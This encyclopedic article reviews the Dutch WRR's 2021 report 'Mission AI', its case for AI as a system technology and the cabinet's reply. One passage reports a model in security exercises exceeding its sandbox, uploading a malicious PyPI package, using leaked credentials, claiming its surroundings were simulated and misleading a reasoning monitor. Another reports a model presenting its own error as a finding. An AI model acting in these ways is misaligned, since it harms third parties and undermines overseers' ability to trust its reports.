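# Mission AI: the Dutch government council's 2021 report on artificial intelligence as a system technology

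## The council, its members and the government's question (1972–2021)

*Opgave AI* (*Mission AI: The New System Technology*), by Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, is a report on artificial intelligence that the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, its Dutch initials) delivered to the Dutch government in November 2021. The WRR is an independent body that advises government and parliament on long-term questions. The report, some five hundred pages long, compares AI with the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer, and sets government five tasks for fitting AI into society.

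The cabinet asked the council for this advice in June 2018. Before the council answered, the government published its own AI strategy, a court struck down the legal basis of a state fraud-detection system, and a scandal over childcare benefits brought down the cabinet.

### The council

The WRR began in provisional form in 1972, and an act of 30 June 1976 made it permanent. It studies issues that cut across policy fields and have a large effect on society, so its reports range from health care to digital government. According to the WRR's *Council members* page, the council has five to eleven members, who may serve up to two five-year terms. The members do research and write reports themselves, together with a scientific staff, and make decisions collectively.

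The council is independent, although the politicians who receive its advice also choose its members. The king appoints each member by royal decree on the prime minister's nomination, as the Staatscourant's *Besluit van 19 maart 2019 nr. 2019000562* (2019) did for Suzanne Hulscher. Members take no instructions, and Leiden University's *Professor Andrea Evers appointed member of the Scientific Council for Government* (2023) describes them as independent and free from interference. The council also publishes everything it produces, so a minister cannot withhold a report they dislike.

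The cabinet has to respond to a WRR report, though it is free to disagree. The WRR ends its covering letter to *Opgave AI* by invoking its founding act and asking for the findings of the council of ministers. It used nearly the same words to end the letter that went with its health care report two months earlier.

An outside committee, the Commissie-Subramaniam, evaluated the council's work over 2017–2022 in *Ruimte voor bezinning* ("Room for reflection", 2023). The title is partly a conclusion about the council's core task. The council's reflection on AI took almost three and a half years.

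### Who wrote the report

The report presents the views of the whole council, which had eight members in 2021: Catrien Bijleveld, Arnoud Boot, Mark Bovens, Godfried Engbersen, Suzanne Hulscher, Corien Prins, Marianne de Visser and Casper de Vries. They came from fields including criminology, banking, neurology and water engineering, and none of them was an AI researcher.

Six people wrote the report. Prins, the chair, was the council member responsible for the project, and Bovens was the other council member on the team. Haroon Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers coordinated the work, and Eline de Jong and Monique Steijns were staff members. Reijer Passchier also belonged to the group during 2019 and part of 2020 but left the staff before publication.

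Prins is a lawyer who has spent her career on information technology. When the cabinet nominated her as chair, she was dean of Tilburg Law School and professor of law and information technology there, according to the WRR's *Appointment of new chairman of Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy* (2016). She had led Tilburg's institute for law, technology and society until 2008, then sat on the council as an ordinary member until 2013. While she was a member, the WRR published *iOverheid*, its study of digital government. She was due to start as chair on 1 April 2017.

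Her public position on AI is easiest to find in the covering letter, which she signed with the council's secretary, Frans Brom. They wrote that government must prepare more actively for a society in which AI plays a large part, and that nobody can work out beforehand which public values the technology will affect. Public values are the goods people expect government to protect, such as safety, privacy, equal treatment and the rule of law. They also insisted that responsibility for AI should lie with politicians as well as civil servants. Brom came to the subject from ethics. When he took up his post, the WRR (2015) noted that he had run technology assessment at the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research body, and held a chair in the ethics of technology assessment at Utrecht.

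Sheikh holds a chair at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in the strategic governance of global technologies, a field close to the report's chapter on AI and international relations. The English book edition, which Springer published in 2023, lists him, Prins and Schrijvers as authors. The WRR (2025) reported in February of that year that Tilburg, Prins's old university, had given her an additional post as university professor.

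As of December 2026, she still chairs the council. Rijksoverheid's *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR* (2026) announced that she will leave in January 2027 after ten years and that Dirk Schoenmaker will succeed her on 1 February. Schoenmaker is a professor of finance in Rotterdam who works on sustainable finance, central banks and European integration.

Three other members from 2021, Bijleveld, Hulscher and de Vries, were still on the WRR's membership list in January 2026. The newer members were Paul 't Hart, Ab Klink, Maarten Lindeboom and Tanja van der Lippe. The list also included Andrea Evers and Mathieu Segers, each with a cross beside their name, which usually means the person has died. Bovens was no longer listed, so when Prins leaves, none of the report's six authors will remain on the council.

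### What the cabinet asked

The state secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate submitted the request on the cabinet's behalf on 11 June 2018 (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2021). With AI spreading to nearly every sector, the cabinet wanted research across disciplines into AI's impact on public values. It also wanted to know whether government needed additional instruments to use AI's opportunities and deal with its challenges.

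The first part of the request was very broad. It covered equal treatment, freedom of choice, safety, health and good decision-making, control over AI systems and liability for them, and older digital problems such as privacy, cybersecurity and the power of technology companies. There was already plenty of research on each of these. According to the WRR's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the government lacked an overarching study to complement the existing ones, which could also suggest a direction for the European debate.

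The WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2018), a record of the project's kick-off meeting, lists the cabinet's hopes for AI: predicting crimes and health risks, finding unwanted content on social media, and keeping pupils from dropping out of school. The same page lists worries about discrimination, undesirable steering of citizens' behaviour, and the difficulty of checking and correcting AI systems. With hindsight, it is striking that the record presents crime prediction as an opportunity, seemingly without connecting it to the challenge of discrimination.

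More than seventy people from ministries, companies, universities and advisory bodies attended that meeting on 2 October 2018, and the prime minister joined for the first part. The science journalist Bennie Mols pointed out that the Netherlands, unlike a growing number of countries, had no national AI strategy. Catelijne Muller, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, argued against giving AI systems legal personality because existing liability law could handle them and legal personality would weaken that law's deterrent effect. In the discussion, participants called a robot judge unthinkable and asked how good an algorithm must be before anyone may trust it, using the allocation of Amsterdam children to schools as an example.

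### The Dutch setting

The missing strategy arrived a year later, in October 2019, when state secretary Mona Keijzer presented the Strategic Action Plan for AI, the country's first national plan for the technology. With it the cabinet sent parliament a letter on AI, public values and human rights, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2019), which surveyed the risks to those values and the measures against them. The letter covered much of what the cabinet had asked the WRR to study sixteen months earlier. Any list of values and measures from the council would now have followed the cabinet's own, so a report that took a longer view had more to add.

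Two affairs then changed the Dutch debate. The first concerned SyRI, the System Risk Indication, which let public bodies link the personal data they held about residents and flag people for investigation into benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil society groups sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found that the law left the system too opaque for anyone to check and so failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on privacy.

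In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over many years and demanded back their childcare benefit, often the whole sum over a small error. Families fell into heavy debt. A risk model helped select applications for closer checks and counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, but officials, lawmakers and courts were responsible for the harsh recovery rules and the rejection of parents' appeals. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

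Prins and colleagues mention SyRI and the benefits scandal only briefly, as recent Dutch controversies. They expected much to go wrong while AI was new in society, and compared this period with the early years of the car, before seat belts, number plates and driving tests. The comparison fits SyRI reasonably well, because the safeguards in the law were inadequate. It is less convincing for the benefits scandal, in which the administration broke a ban on discrimination that was already decades old.

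### How the council worked

The project group read the scientific and policy literature and spoke with more than 170 outside experts, including people from municipalities, regulators, companies, universities, civil society organisations and the Dutch AI Coalition, a partnership that promotes AI in the Netherlands. The group visited NATO and the French government, and met several times with members of both houses of parliament and with the civil servants who coordinated AI policy between ministries.

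The WRR also commissioned five working papers:

- Mols, who had spoken at the kick-off, compared the AI policies of different countries.
- Sjoerd Bakker and Pim Korsten of the think tank FreedomLab treated AI as a general purpose technology, the economists' term for a technology with many uses across the economy.
- A team at the research organisation TNO mapped the technology that AI depends on in the Netherlands.
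- Ernst Hirsch Ballin wrote on human rights as touchstones for AI.
- Steijns looked at civil society organisations as a counterweight.

Some of this advice came from insiders. Steijns co-wrote the report, and Hirsch Ballin (2023) describes himself as a full council member until 2020 and an advisory member after that. The FreedomLab paper probably mattered most for the final argument, since the council based its term "system technology" on the economists' idea.

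Six outside readers commented on a late draft. Luc Steels, an emeritus professor of AI in Brussels, brought technical expertise that the council lacked. The others were Marleen Stikker and Tom Demeyer of Waag, an Amsterdam organisation that works on technology and society; Stavros Zouridis of the Dutch Safety Board; the media scholar José van Dijck; and the innovation researcher Koen Frenken. Prins and colleagues thank them but don't record what they objected to.

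The report went to Rutte on 5 November 2021, when he was leading a caretaker cabinet that had resigned ten months earlier. A month later, the minister of Economic Affairs forwarded it to parliament without a substantive response. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat cited the report's length, the complexity of the tasks and the number of recommendations, and left the response to the next cabinet. That response, the Kabinet's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), is dated 7 October 2022.

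### What counted as AI

Participants at the kick-off meeting had complained that "AI" was a catch-all term, so *Mission AI* had to define it. The report uses the definition from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, the European Commission's advisory group to which Muller belonged. That group defined AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment" and take action, with some degree of autonomy, to achieve specific goals.

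Prins and colleagues reached their definition of AI by elimination. Defining AI as any use of algorithms would include pocket calculators and cookbook recipes. Defining it as a computer with the full intelligence of a human being would leave nothing to advise on, because no such computer existed in 2021. Calling it the imitation of complex human skills only restates the name. They also considered limiting the term to deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances in image recognition and game playing, but decided against it because most AI in Dutch government used less advanced methods and still raised serious questions. That definition would have excluded those systems, probably including the sort of risk-scoring software that had just caused so much trouble.

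Their other reason for keeping the definition open was that the meaning of "AI" changes over time. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, commentators saw a machine approaching human intelligence. People now see a chess program on a phone as ordinary software. The writer Pamela McCorduck calls this the AI effect. Once a computer can do something, people decide that it was only calculation. The report was meant to last for decades, so its definition could not depend on what seemed impressive in 2021.

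Mission AI partly concedes that this definition has a weakness. It admits that "some degree of autonomy" is vague and points out that a similar definition, by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, would cover a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off to reach a target. The expert group's wording has much the same problem. A thermostat analyses its environment and acts on its own towards a goal, so only the word "intelligent" excludes it, and the definition was supposed to explain that word. This would be a serious defect for a court or regulator deciding whether a particular system falls under a rule. The WRR was writing policy advice and could accept an imprecise boundary, so long as the definition covered both the simple scoring models already used in Dutch offices and techniques that nobody had yet invented.

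## The 2021 argument: why AI was compared with electricity and the combustion engine

By 2021 people in the technology business often compared AI with electricity. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had done so, as had Eric Schmidt and Sundar Pichai of Google. Pichai had also compared AI with fire. At the launch of the Dutch AI strategy in 2019, one participant called AI a basic technology like electricity and the combustion engine. Prins and colleagues noticed that almost nobody had worked the comparison out, so they spent chapter 3 of *Opgave AI* on it. They wanted practical guidance from the comparison. If AI is the same type of technology as electricity, the history of electricity gives some idea of what a society has to do to absorb it.

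### Three criteria

They began with the idea of a general purpose technology, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in a 1992 article. Such a technology meets three criteria:

- It is pervasive, which means that it spreads across many sectors, production processes and products.
- It has great potential for technical improvement, so it keeps getting cheaper and more efficient.
- It leads to complementary innovations, the new products and methods that people build around it, and these raise productivity in the wider economy.

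A lawnmower or a toaster fails the first test because it has only one use. Most scholars accept the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and information technology as examples.

The council could easily show that AI met the first two criteria. Companies and public bodies already used it in factories, farming, finance, entertainment and medicine. Computing power was doubling about every two years, and researchers kept finding better techniques. For the third criterion, the council had some examples of higher productivity, but it wrote that the technology was at too early a stage to prove the gain convincingly. It relied instead on forecasts from Accenture, PwC, McKinsey and Deloitte, which sell advice on adopting AI. Yet one page earlier it had written that all three properties apply to AI convincingly. It would have been more accurate to say that AI clearly met two criteria and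 would probably meet the third.

Five years later, that prediction has only partly come true. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI write that models keep mastering new benchmarks while their economic impact seems to grow more slowly, which they call a "productivity paradox". Electricity had one too, and it took years to make the economy more productive on balance, so a delay is consistent with the comparison but doesn't confirm it.

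"General-purpose technology" is a loose category. By one count, scholars have applied the label to 28 technologies, some as old as bronze-working and the domestication of animals. A technology can also matter enormously without being general, as the printing press and the steamship did with only a few uses each. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari objects that this literature focuses too narrowly on single technologies, when the large effects come from blocks of them. In computing, the block consists of semiconductors, computers, software and network equipment. Prins and colleagues cite these objections, and their own term, "system technology", addresses some of them.

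### A term of the council's own

The council replaced the economists' term "general purpose technology" with "system technology" partly because it cared more about qualitative changes, such as the railway's effect on the layout of cities or the car's effect on the power of the police. Much of the economic literature instead tries to measure growth, which takes complicated models with a huge number of variables.

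The council also wanted to avoid arguments over how to divide technological history into periods. Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions since the Industrial Revolution, Klaus Schwab counts four industrial revolutions, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee count two machine ages. Some of them give exact start and end dates. Policy advice doesn't depend on which count is right, and the council didn't choose one.

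The word "system" has two senses here. One refers to the technology, which works only together with other components. Electricity needs generators, cables and batteries, and AI needs data and hardware. This sense partly answers Nuvolari's objection. The other refers to the systems and processes in society that the technology changes over a long period of adaptation, practice and negotiation. In the English edition of *Mission AI*, Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers call system technologies a rare type with "a systemic impact on society".

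The new term makes the thesis harder to test. Anyone can check, at least roughly, whether productivity has risen, but it is much less clear what would show that AI had failed to change society qualitatively, since nearly any widely used technology would meet that standard. The council also says that it draws on history pragmatically, for relevant parallels, and its four main cases are all technologies that succeeded. It discusses genetically modified crops, which Europe largely kept out, only as a side example.

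Among system technologies, the council thought AI most like electricity. People can touch a steam engine or a combustion engine, but electricity and AI are useful only as part of a product or service, as with electricity in a lamp or radio and AI in a watch or thermostat. The two also have similar histories. Curious researchers developed both for a long time without knowing what profitable uses would follow, whereas the developers of the combustion engine knew early on what it was for, and commercial motives soon played a part.

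Prins and colleagues also considered how AI's era differs from those of earlier technologies. The steam engine arrived in an England whose government mostly left business alone, and factory workers, busy earning enough to eat, had little say. Today campaigners, researchers and journalists get involved early. Trajtenberg adds that people now expect a larger share of the gains from new technology and are less willing to accept its downsides. However, AI developed at a time of considerable resistance to government steering of the economy.

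### What the older technologies teach

The council's first lesson is that embedding, the process in which a technology and a society adapt to each other, takes decades. A shop first scanned a barcode in the mid-1970s, and it took another thirty years for organisations along the whole supply chain to change their technology and working methods enough to make barcodes normal. Factories had to reorganise around the cabling to use electricity.

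This gave the council an answer to both optimists and sceptics in the 2021 debate about AI. It agreed with optimists that AI would make many new things possible, but thought they underestimated how hard it is to fit those things into society. It also accepted that the obstacles sceptics pointed to were real, but not that they were a reason to dismiss the technology. The WRR (2023) repeated the timescale in an animation about the report, describing a major transition during "the coming decades".

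The second lesson is that nobody can foresee a new technology's effects. Thomas Edison intended the gramophone for office dictation. People expected the car to clean up cities, and it did rid the streets of horse manure, which stank and spread disease, but hardly anyone considered that cars would pollute too. Low-energy light bulbs increased energy use because people put them in places they had never lit before, such as gardens. Shoshana Zuboff, who writes about the technology industry, calls one source of such mistakes the "horseless carriage syndrome", in which people understand a new thing as an improved version of an old one. The council suspected that the phrase "self-driving car" might be another example.

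The council concluded from this that everyone should be very cautious about confident scenarios and linear extrapolation from past trends. It did not always follow this advice, for example in its judgement on human-level AI.

The third lesson is that rules can help a technology spread. Seat belts, insurance, inspections and driving tests made cars safer, and the council argues that driving would probably have been less popular without them. Early trains were dangerous and filthy until standards improved them. Nineteenth-century food producers put chalk and plaster in milk to make it whiter, and protecting consumers required labels, inspectors and laws.

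This is persuasive against the claim the council was disputing, that all regulation hurts innovation, but it doesn't show that any particular rule helps. Prins and colleagues accept that some rules block a technology, and give the ban on military uses of nuclear technology as an example. Their evidence also consists of rules that look sensible after decades of trial and error, whereas governments have to write rules for AI before they know which ones will help.

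The council also refused to list the public values at stake, even though the cabinet had asked about AI's impact on them, because a technology with so many uses can affect any value in unpredictable ways. If nobody could say beforehand that the car would affect the air in cities, or that running water would spare housewives one of their heaviest chores, a list drawn up in 2021 would soon mislead.

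That is a fair reading of the history, though it is rather lenient toward the council. A government told that every value might be at stake still has to decide what to protect first, and after SyRI and the benefits scandal, privacy and equal treatment were easy guesses. Prins and colleagues did grant that lists help with current problems.

### Machines as capable as people

In Chapter 4, the council discusses what it calls myths about AI. One is that AI will soon match humans in every area, a level of ability known as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

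The council argued mainly from past disappointments. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but almost 95 percent of the answers on that show are titles of Wikipedia pages. In 2017 the MD Anderson Cancer Center stopped working with Watson because some of its recommendations were "unsafe and incorrect". AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go but could do little else. Since at least 2012 people had been saying that self-driving cars were a few years away. Prins and colleagues likened such advances to trying to reach the moon by climbing ever taller trees, an image they borrowed from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of AI hype.

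Mission AI concluded that all AI at the time was narrow, meaning that each system served specific tasks. Matching humans was far out of reach with existing methods and would first require fundamental breakthroughs. The report considered it much more likely that AI would overtake people in additional narrow fields in the coming years.

But the council didn't think the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was silly. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superhuman AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that nobody is colonising Mars yet, whereas companies are already investing heavily in AGI. He likened Ng's attitude to building a train, pointing it at a cliff and telling everyone to relax because the fuel will run out first. The council rightly sided with Russell.

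In 2021 it was normal to write that all AI is narrow, but this is now false. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, a single system can fill in online forms, do research, analyse scientific data, build a website and check that it works. OpenAI also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests whether models can find their way in environments they have never seen. He said that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of the levels.

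In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, tried a rival model from Anthropic on very different tasks. It planned a business based on the public agendas of 201 local governments and reconstructed a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, which leaves out physical work and most of what people do in their jobs.

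The council's claim about methods has also held up poorly. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Researchers already had the first two in 2021, and AlphaGo had used reinforcement learning. Engineers have improved both a great deal since then, and some of those improvements could be called breakthroughs, but the existing methods had much more room for progress than the council thought.

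The council's warning about the gap between a demonstration and dependable work has survived. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, and none met the standard the group sets for employees. Hong and colleagues report that in the earlier round in October, the two best models satisfied 65 percent of the requirements on average. Every one of those tasks would have needed revision if a person had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

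The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and worst on tasks that needed judgement. This roughly matches a scheme the council took from Russell, in which problems are harder when the situation is only partly visible, the results of actions are uncertain and the goal is far off. But models are improving. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because a model could usually do it in one try, and the group now partly automates its chart-making.

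The council was wrong about how far off general systems were and how much would have to change before they arrived. It correctly expected that AI would produce impressive results before it performed reliably, although the tasks where that gap now shows are far harder than *Jeopardy!*.

### Machines that turn against people

The council also classed as a myth the idea that malicious AI can turn against humanity. Prins and colleagues traced this fear back through *Frankenstein* to Greek mythology. They argued that people who hold it project human traits such as lust for power and fear of death onto machines without good reason. They quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who finds the fear about as sensible as worrying that aeroplanes will one day swoop down and carry off livestock because they can outfly eagles. In his view, intelligence is skill at reaching goals and doesn't supply the goals.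 The council added that malicious AI would require AGI, which was not in sight, and that the subject distracts from existing dangers.

Mission AI took seriously the danger that a machine could do great damage while pursuing a goal people gave it. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found that this included his food and his family. His modern example is the software that picks posts on social media. Its makers wanted more clicks, and according to Russell, the software got them by pushing people towards extreme content, which made their preferences more predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a very intelligent machine that has to make as many paperclips as possible and wipes out humanity first so that nobody can stop it.

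Bostrom's example is an odd choice for a passage that calls hostile AI a myth, because his machine kills people. The council rejected the idea that AI would have an evil motive, but described a catastrophe without one as the more realistic risk. Readers who remember only the heading will be more reassured than the argument warrants.

Events in 2026 provide a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Each model had to find information hidden on a target machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model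 used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, and no attempt to hide evidence. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. The company was judging its own models, and it has asked the evaluation group METR to investigate independently. On the evidence so far, though, this is very close to the danger the council described, because a capable system pursued the goal people gave it and harmed others in the process.

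The incidents fit less well with the council's remark that even an autonomous weapon is technically no different from a chess computer, which is given the goal of winning and calculates a move. Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence otherwise. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in the exercise with clearer signs that it was real, its behaviour hardly changed until the proof was unambiguous. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outsider would see the answer. A chess computer does neither of these things, and although the behaviour isn't malice, it is more than a machine taking a badly worded goal too literally.

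The council's judgement about motives has therefore held up reasonably well, but its other reason for reassurance, that AGI was nowhere in sight, mostly no longer holds.

### Speed and autonomy

One objection to the historical comparison is that AI is advancing much faster than barcodes or electric motors did. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by MIT researchers that AI's success rate on the tasks they analysed rises by up to 11 percentage points a year. They expect most models to complete 80 to 95 percent of text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient level by 2029.

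The council argued in 2021 that a technology may spread across the world faster than before, but making it work in practice and getting people to trust it depend on social processes that do not necessarily speed up. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) offers decent support for this. It reviewed three tests of digital work outside programming and concluded that even high scores would not mean that AI could take over a profession from start to finish, because the test tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

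Even so, parts of the process are moving quickly. Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026, and one in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1 percent of respondents. These are tasks rather than whole jobs, but the barcode was not nearly as widely used this early.

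The council's reply also leaves out that AI can do some of the embedding itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard into a games console, the model found no public instructions, so it read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate the keys and wrote six games. If models can build their own connections to older equipment, one of the reasons electricity took so long applies less to AI. People will still need training, and courts and parliaments will still be slow. The whole process may well take decades, but governments probably cannot count on having as long to write the rules as they had with the car.

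Autonomy is harder to fit into the comparison. Prins and colleagues used a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A car's brake acts on another technology, the wheels, but a person presses the pedal. AI allows one technology to direct a second that acts on a third, with nobody involved. Some speed cameras already work this way. The system photographs a car, establishes that it was speeding and has a fine sent to the owner. The council recognised this as a distinctive feature of AI and said it raises questions about human control and responsibility. Yet apart from the computer, the older technologies from which it drew lessons all had a human operator. Driving tests and insurance, for example, are designed around the driver.

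The council's best defence is that it never promised history would repeat itself. It looked for broad patterns, such as how societies make a dangerous technology ordinary through a long series of standards, inspections and corrections. That pattern could hold whether or not a human operates the technology. Anthropic responded to its incidents in much this way, with better isolation, more monitoring and new tests before release. But some of its new monitors read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and that reasoning can mislead them, a problem vehicle inspectors never had. These monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

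## The five tasks, the recommendations and the cabinet's answer (2021–2022)

The council drew five tasks for government from the history of older technologies: demystification, contextualisation, engagement, regulation and positioning. Prins and colleagues made two recommendations for each task and a final one on how government should organise itself. They expected companies to do much of the work of making AI useful, and some myths to fade with experience. They therefore made recommendations only where they thought government had to take extra initiative.

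Six members of the government signed the cabinet's answer of 7 October 2022: Micky Adriaansens (Economic Affairs and Climate), Alexandra van Huffelen (state secretary for digitalisation), Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (Justice and Security), Franc Weerwind (Legal Protection), Wopke Hoekstra (Foreign Affairs) and Liesje Schreinemacher (Foreign Trade and Development Cooperation). The Dutch cabinet (2022) agreed that AI is a system technology and needs lasting attention from the whole of government. It also repeated a McKinsey estimate that AI could contribute up to 1.4 percent of GDP in growth a year. The detailed answers are in an eighteen-page annex, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*.

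The cabinet seldom rejected a recommendation outright. It usually endorsed the recommendation, then listed what ministries were already doing or pointed to EU law, especially the AI Act, then a draft regulation. Classifying its answers therefore takes some judgement. In the table, "redirected" means that the cabinet agreed with the aim but offered mainly existing policy or EU law.

| Task | Recommendation | Cabinet's answer |
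|---|---|---|
| Demystification | Make learning about AI an explicit aim of government | Redirected to existing programmes |
| Demystification | Build public understanding, starting with algorithm registers | Adopted |
| Contextualisation | Choose a Dutch "AI identity" | Declined |
| Contextualisation | Train and certify people who work with AI | Redirected to the draft AI Act |
| Engagement | Strengthen civil society organisations | Redirected to existing schemes |
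| Engagement | Organise feedback between developers, users and affected people | Redirected to the draft AI Act and existing schemes |
| Regulation | Draw up a broad legislative agenda | Declined |
| Regulation | Legislate on surveillance, dependence on companies and concentrated power | Redirected to EU law |
| Positioning | Conduct AI diplomacy, especially within the EU | Adopted |
| Positioning | Defend the country against information war and digital dictatorship | Redirected to existing policy, with one request declined |
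| Closing | Set up an AI coordination centre, anchored in a ministerial subcouncil | Declined in favour of a committee of officials |

According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), an opposition MP called the cabinet's reply one big evasive manoeuvre. That criticism is unfair to the answer on registers but fits several of the others.

### Demystification

The question behind this task is "What are we talking about?" The council thought that exaggerated hopes, such as the myth of imminent human-level AI, lead to careless projects and then disappointment, while exaggerated fears keep people from using AI where it would help.

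The Dutch government had made both mistakes, in the council's view. During the covid-19 pandemic it announced a coronavirus app before establishing what an app would add to the work of doctors and health services. It then held an "appathon" to find one, but no candidate met the requirements. SyRI and the benefits scandal led to the opposite mistake, a fear of algorithms in general. The council advised agencies to make learning an explicit aim, start with small projects, evaluate them often and leave some room for mistakes. It also advised them to sign contracts that give them access to their suppliers' data and algorithms.

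To illustrate the fear, the council cited a May 2021 vote in parliament to ban discriminatory algorithms in government, and objected that AI can also serve positive discrimination. The example is unfortunate, because such a ban was hardly a sign of technophobia so soon after the benefits scandal.

The Dutch cabinet agreed with the points about learning and small projects. It listed courses for civil servants, an innovation budget and partnerships with universities, and admitted in a footnote that government could not quickly resolve its shortage of specialists. It did not take up the point about contracts.

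For the wider public, the council wanted "AI wisdom", meaning enough practical understanding to put news about AI in perspective and to cope with the technology in daily life. The first step was an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use, with their purpose and expected effects. Amsterdam already had a register covering uses including parking checks, illegal renting and crowd monitoring. It described the data used to train each algorithm and how staff used its predictions. Prins and colleagues warned that a register is of little use unless people discuss its contents and officials respond to the problems they find, so they wanted periodic evaluation to be mandatory. They also advised government to be careful with its language, as SyRI, for example, was originally named "Black Box".

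The cabinet adopted this recommendation. It would set up a register of at least the high-risk algorithms and eventually require government bodies by law to take part. Entries would cover an algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and whether its use was proportionate. The cabinet promised to review the register's principles over the coming year, which is less than the standing duty the council wanted. It also set aside 2 million euros a year from 2022 to 2026 for people's digital skills.

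The cabinet accepted this recommendation more clearly than any other, but the council's report was not the only reason. The lower house had voted for a register in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry into the benefits scandal, and by June the cabinet was already looking into one.

### Contextualisation

A system that works in a laboratory may fail in a hospital or on a farm, so the council's next question was "How will it work?" If government neglected this question, systems would run badly for lack of good data and networks, and users who did not know how to handle the systems would misuse or reject them.

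The council called adapting the surroundings to a machine "enveloping". The car needed roads, and the self-driving car may need clearer markings and signs, or industrial sites where companies can test it safely. Companies can't always make such changes alone, and no government can make them everywhere. The council therefore asked for a Dutch "AI identity", a choice of fields in which the country most wants to develop and use AI. Candidates included horticulture and logistics, where Dutch business is strong, and health care, where the state has a special responsibility. Government could then use its purchasing to support AI in those fields.

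The Dutch cabinet declined to favour particular sectors. It wrote that because AI has such broad effects, it preferred to steer towards knowledge that many sectors can use, such as ways of sharing data. This used the council's own premise against it: if AI is a system technology, it is unclear why the government should favour horticulture over banking. The council could have replied that even general infrastructure requires specific choices, and the cabinet had no answer to the council's point about adapting the surroundings in which AI is used.

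The cabinet kept the word "identity" but used it for a value. It said Dutch AI should be human-centred, meaning transparent, explainable and free of discrimination. It also mentioned five research laboratories that study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI, and a grant of 21.3 million euros for a project on "the algorithmic society". Human-centred AI is a rather weak national identity, because few governments would say they want the opposite.

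The council's other recommendation concerned the people who work with AI. The Dutch police's crime prediction system had sent officers to prevent car theft in parks where cars are not allowed, because car thefts happen near gatherings and people gather in parks. Anyone with common sense would ignore that advice, but people who have often seen an algorithm get things right become less inclined to doubt it, especially under work pressure.

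The council therefore proposed an "AI licence", comparable to a diving certificate, with some theory, a lot of practice and continuing education. Most people would not need one, just as people can use electricity without being qualified electricians. The council left open exactly who should hold a licence and whether the government should make it compulsory.

In reply, the cabinet pointed to the draft AI Act. Developers would have to design their systems so that people can oversee them, and users would have to assign this oversight to someone with suitable competence, training and authority. The cabinet expected technical standards to explain later what "suitable" meant. These rules partly overlap with the proposed licence, but they put the duty on the organisation, while a licence would show that a particular person had practised. The council knew about the draft Act when it made its proposal,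 and wanted the licence in addition.

### Engagement

The council's third question was "Who must be involved?" It asked this because large companies and governments, which have the means and the motive, are usually the first to use a system technology, and other groups get involved later. When cities made room for the car, for example, they forced mostly poorer people off the road. The council warned that without wider involvement AI would deepen existing inequalities and threaten the rights of weaker groups.

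Amnesty International and digital rights organisations such as Bits of Freedom already followed AI closely. Trade unions, tenants' associations and patients' groups knew much less about it, although they understood the people whom AI might harm. The council wanted government to support these groups with subsidies and training, and to consult them early when making policy. It also thought works councils, which represent employees inside Dutch companies, were underused. An employer needs the works council's consent to process personal data about staff, but works councils often gave too little attention to systems that track employees.

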